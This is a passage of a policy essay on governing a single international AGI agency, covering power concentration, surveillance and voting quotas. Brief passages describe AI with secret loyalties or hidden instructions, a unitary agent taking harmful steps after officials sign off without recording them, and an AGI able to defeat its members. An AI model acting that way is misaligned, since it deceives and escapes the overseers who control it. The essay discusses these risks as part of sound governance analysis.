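If several governments are in charge and one becomes authoritarian, the others can resist. Forethought thinks having several governments matters much more than including every country. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. These ratios are meant to show how much moral diversity each step adds. But they are a strange way to measure fairness, because going from 100 million people to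 eight billion adds 7.9 billion, 79 times as many as the first step.

Forethought also worries that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military could be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a coalition, the figure was 31%. This is some evidence for starting with democracies, but 31% is still a large share, and opinions about national government may not carry over to a body that controls an AGI.

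A shared body would have rules about who decides what, as companies and many dictatorships do, but its members could defend those rules with their own courts, spies and armies. That advantage would last only until the AGI could defeat the members, so they would need physical safeguards, such as the divided keys in Forethought's design, before then.

Another way to spread power is to have several AGI projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* offers a best guess that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. This view is in some tension with Forethought's support elsewhere for a single international project. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, acknowledges that separate projects may find it harder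 to coordinate on high safety standards.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A government could then use one company's AI to check another's for hidden instructions or secret loyalties. A single AGI would rule this out, because in Bullock's world a government could check the agency's AGI only with weaker systems or with the AGI itself. This seems to me the strongest objection to having only one AGI, because no voting rule can replace an independent source of expertise.

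### The narrow corridor

Fear of concentrated power can also lead to the opposite mistake of leaving government too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state so strong that it suppresses society and one too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. Free countries stay in the corridor because state and society keep pushing back against each other, and a new technology can upset that balance.

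AGI could strengthen the state by automating surveillance. Police now mostly look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but an AI system could watch every camera all the time. Bullock and colleagues warn that this could lead to "perfect enforcement" of laws that legislators wrote expecting officers to use discretion. Their example is Tesla, which had to recall driving software in 2022 because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. A government that punished every driver who did this would seem oppressive, even though the law already forbids it.

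Citizens could lose influence too. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If an AGI did most of the work, a general strike would put much less pressure on a government.

AGI could also weaken the state if private groups adopted it faster than governments did. People could use it to hide money in complicated financial structures or to create convincing false identities. Billions of AI agents might generate more activity than any regulator could follow, and malicious groups could manipulate elections or organise insurgencies. Bullock and colleagues think free societies have to avoid a weakened state as well as despotism.

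They are theorizing about national governments, and they do not test the theory. Applied to a global agency, it suggests that a monopoly would reduce the danger of collapse by keeping AGI away from criminals and private armies, but would increase the danger of despotism. Society would also be less able to restrain the agency than a national government, because there is no world electorate to vote it out, no world press or labour movement to counterbalance it, and nowhere for people who disliked its rule to emigrate to.

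The agency could endanger citizens' liberty without dominating any of its member states. Suppose a government asks for help in finding tax evaders, and the AGI links bank accounts, phone records and travel for 50 million people. The government could use the same system to find everyone who had met a particular journalist. Bullock's provisions for democratic access would have to limit what governments could ask the AGI to do to their own citizens, and many governments would call this interference.

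Bullock and colleagues argue that even if an AGI is controllable, very few people will end up making the decisions unless someone deliberately sets up ways to share control. They recommend privacy technology, a mixture of human and AI officials, and oversight by elected politicians. An international agency could adopt the first two fairly easily, but the politicians overseeing it would answer to different electorates, or in some cases to none.

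### What an open agency can't prevent

An open agency would limit what the AGI could do unseen. Even if a planning model were secretly loyal to one official, the critics would still see its plans. Records of requests would also make it harder for the official to deny having made them.

But separate roles don't constrain the people who set the goals. Suppose the agency's director and most of the planning panel want to disable one member's air defences. The planners write six clear plans. The critics notice that one would probably fail in bad weather, so the panel chooses another. The executors stay within their budget, and the monitors confirm that everything went as planned. The open agency has attacked a member state even though every part of it worked properly.

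Developers could train the models to refuse such goals, but they could do the same with a unitary agent, and whoever controlled the training could remove the refusal. Human reviewers could also reject such goals, but if three votes on a panel of five can approve a plan, the director needs only three accomplices, whereas an ordinary coup might need thousands.

The division of roles does give members more places to attach controls. They could require that:

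- every goal go into a record that all members can read at once;
- critics send their reports to the members as well as to the panel;
- the executors accept only plans that officials from several countries have signed;
- the people who choose plans have no power to appoint the monitors or change the models.

Members could also divide the institution, with one body training the models and separate ones using them. A unitary agent could have some of these controls, but it might decide on harmful steps after the officials had signed off, without recording them. An open agency is therefore useful to members that already share power, but it can't make a director share power. A director who controlled every role could use it very effectively.

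### What a voting rule can do

The Future of Life Institute asked applicants whether decisions should need a simple majority or a larger one. Suppose an agency has five members, with 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 votes, and a proposal passes if the votes for it reach a quota. The members can vote for or against it in 32 combinations, and the table shows how many of these pass the proposal.

| Quota | Can the others outvote the largest member? | Who has a veto? | Divisions that pass a proposal |
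|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Yes | Nobody | 15 of 32 |
| 67 | No | The member with 40 votes | 9 of 32 |
| 76 | No | The members with 40 and 25 votes | 5 of 32 |

At a quota of 51, the four smaller members can overrule the largest with their combined 60 votes. They can still do it without the smallest member, but not if the member with 10 votes changes sides, because that leaves them with only 50. At a quota of 67, their 60 votes are not enough, so nothing passes without the largest member. The largest member needs at least two partners to pass anything.

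Suppose the United States has the 40 votes and China the 25. If a decision needs 51 votes, the United States and the member with 20 votes could use the AGI over China's objections, and the other members together could use it over American objections. Neither country would likely accept this from an institution with the only AGI. If a decision needs 67 votes, the United States could block it, but the other members could still outvote China 75 to 25. China would then have good reason to stay out and build its own AGI.

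To protect both countries, the quota has to be at least 76. Giving each of them 34 votes and keeping the quota at 67 would also work, because the other members plus either country would have only 66. But the two countries, which have about a fifth of the world's people, would then have 68 votes together and could pass anything they liked.

Bullock's design, as described in the 2024 grant summary, has the same problem. The United States, the EU and China would lead the agency. If they had equal votes and decided by simple majority, any two could overrule the third. If all three had to agree, each would have a veto.

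If both great powers had vetoes, neither could openly use the agency against the other, which answers part of Aguirre's worry about attack. But the agency also could not punish either of them, just as the UN Security Council cannot punish a member that holds a veto. An agency that includes both countries probably cannot be safe for them and still be able to discipline them.

The agency would need a voting system that countries could not use AGI to manipulate. Forethought expects that a country could rapidly increase its population after AGI, perhaps by creating digital citizens, so votes based on current population would reward the countries that did this fastest. One vote per country would instead give each person in a country of 3.4 million about 100 times the voting power of a person in the United States. Forethought prefers fixed, unequal votes, but admits that these could become very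 unfair over time.

It would therefore make the whole arrangement temporary, with a binding date for renegotiation, as Intelsat's founders did. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat partly because satellites hadn't made it strong enough to ignore the other members. By the renegotiation date, an AGI might have made whichever member had the most influence over it that strong. The treaty should say that the AGI stops on that date unless the members have agreed new terms, so that no member can keep the old terms by stalling.

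Members could also set different quotas for starting a project and stopping the AGI. If stopping the AGI needed 67 votes, a member with 40 could keep a harmful project running against everyone else's wishes. If starting a project needed 76 votes and stopping it needed only 25, the United States or China could stop the AGI alone, and the member with 20 votes could stop it together with either of the smaller members. A frightened government could then vote to stop the AGI, which would be safer than firing a missile at it. But it could also abuse this power, for example by threatening to halt medical research until it won a trade dispute, or by shutting down the agency's AGI just before its own secret one was ready.
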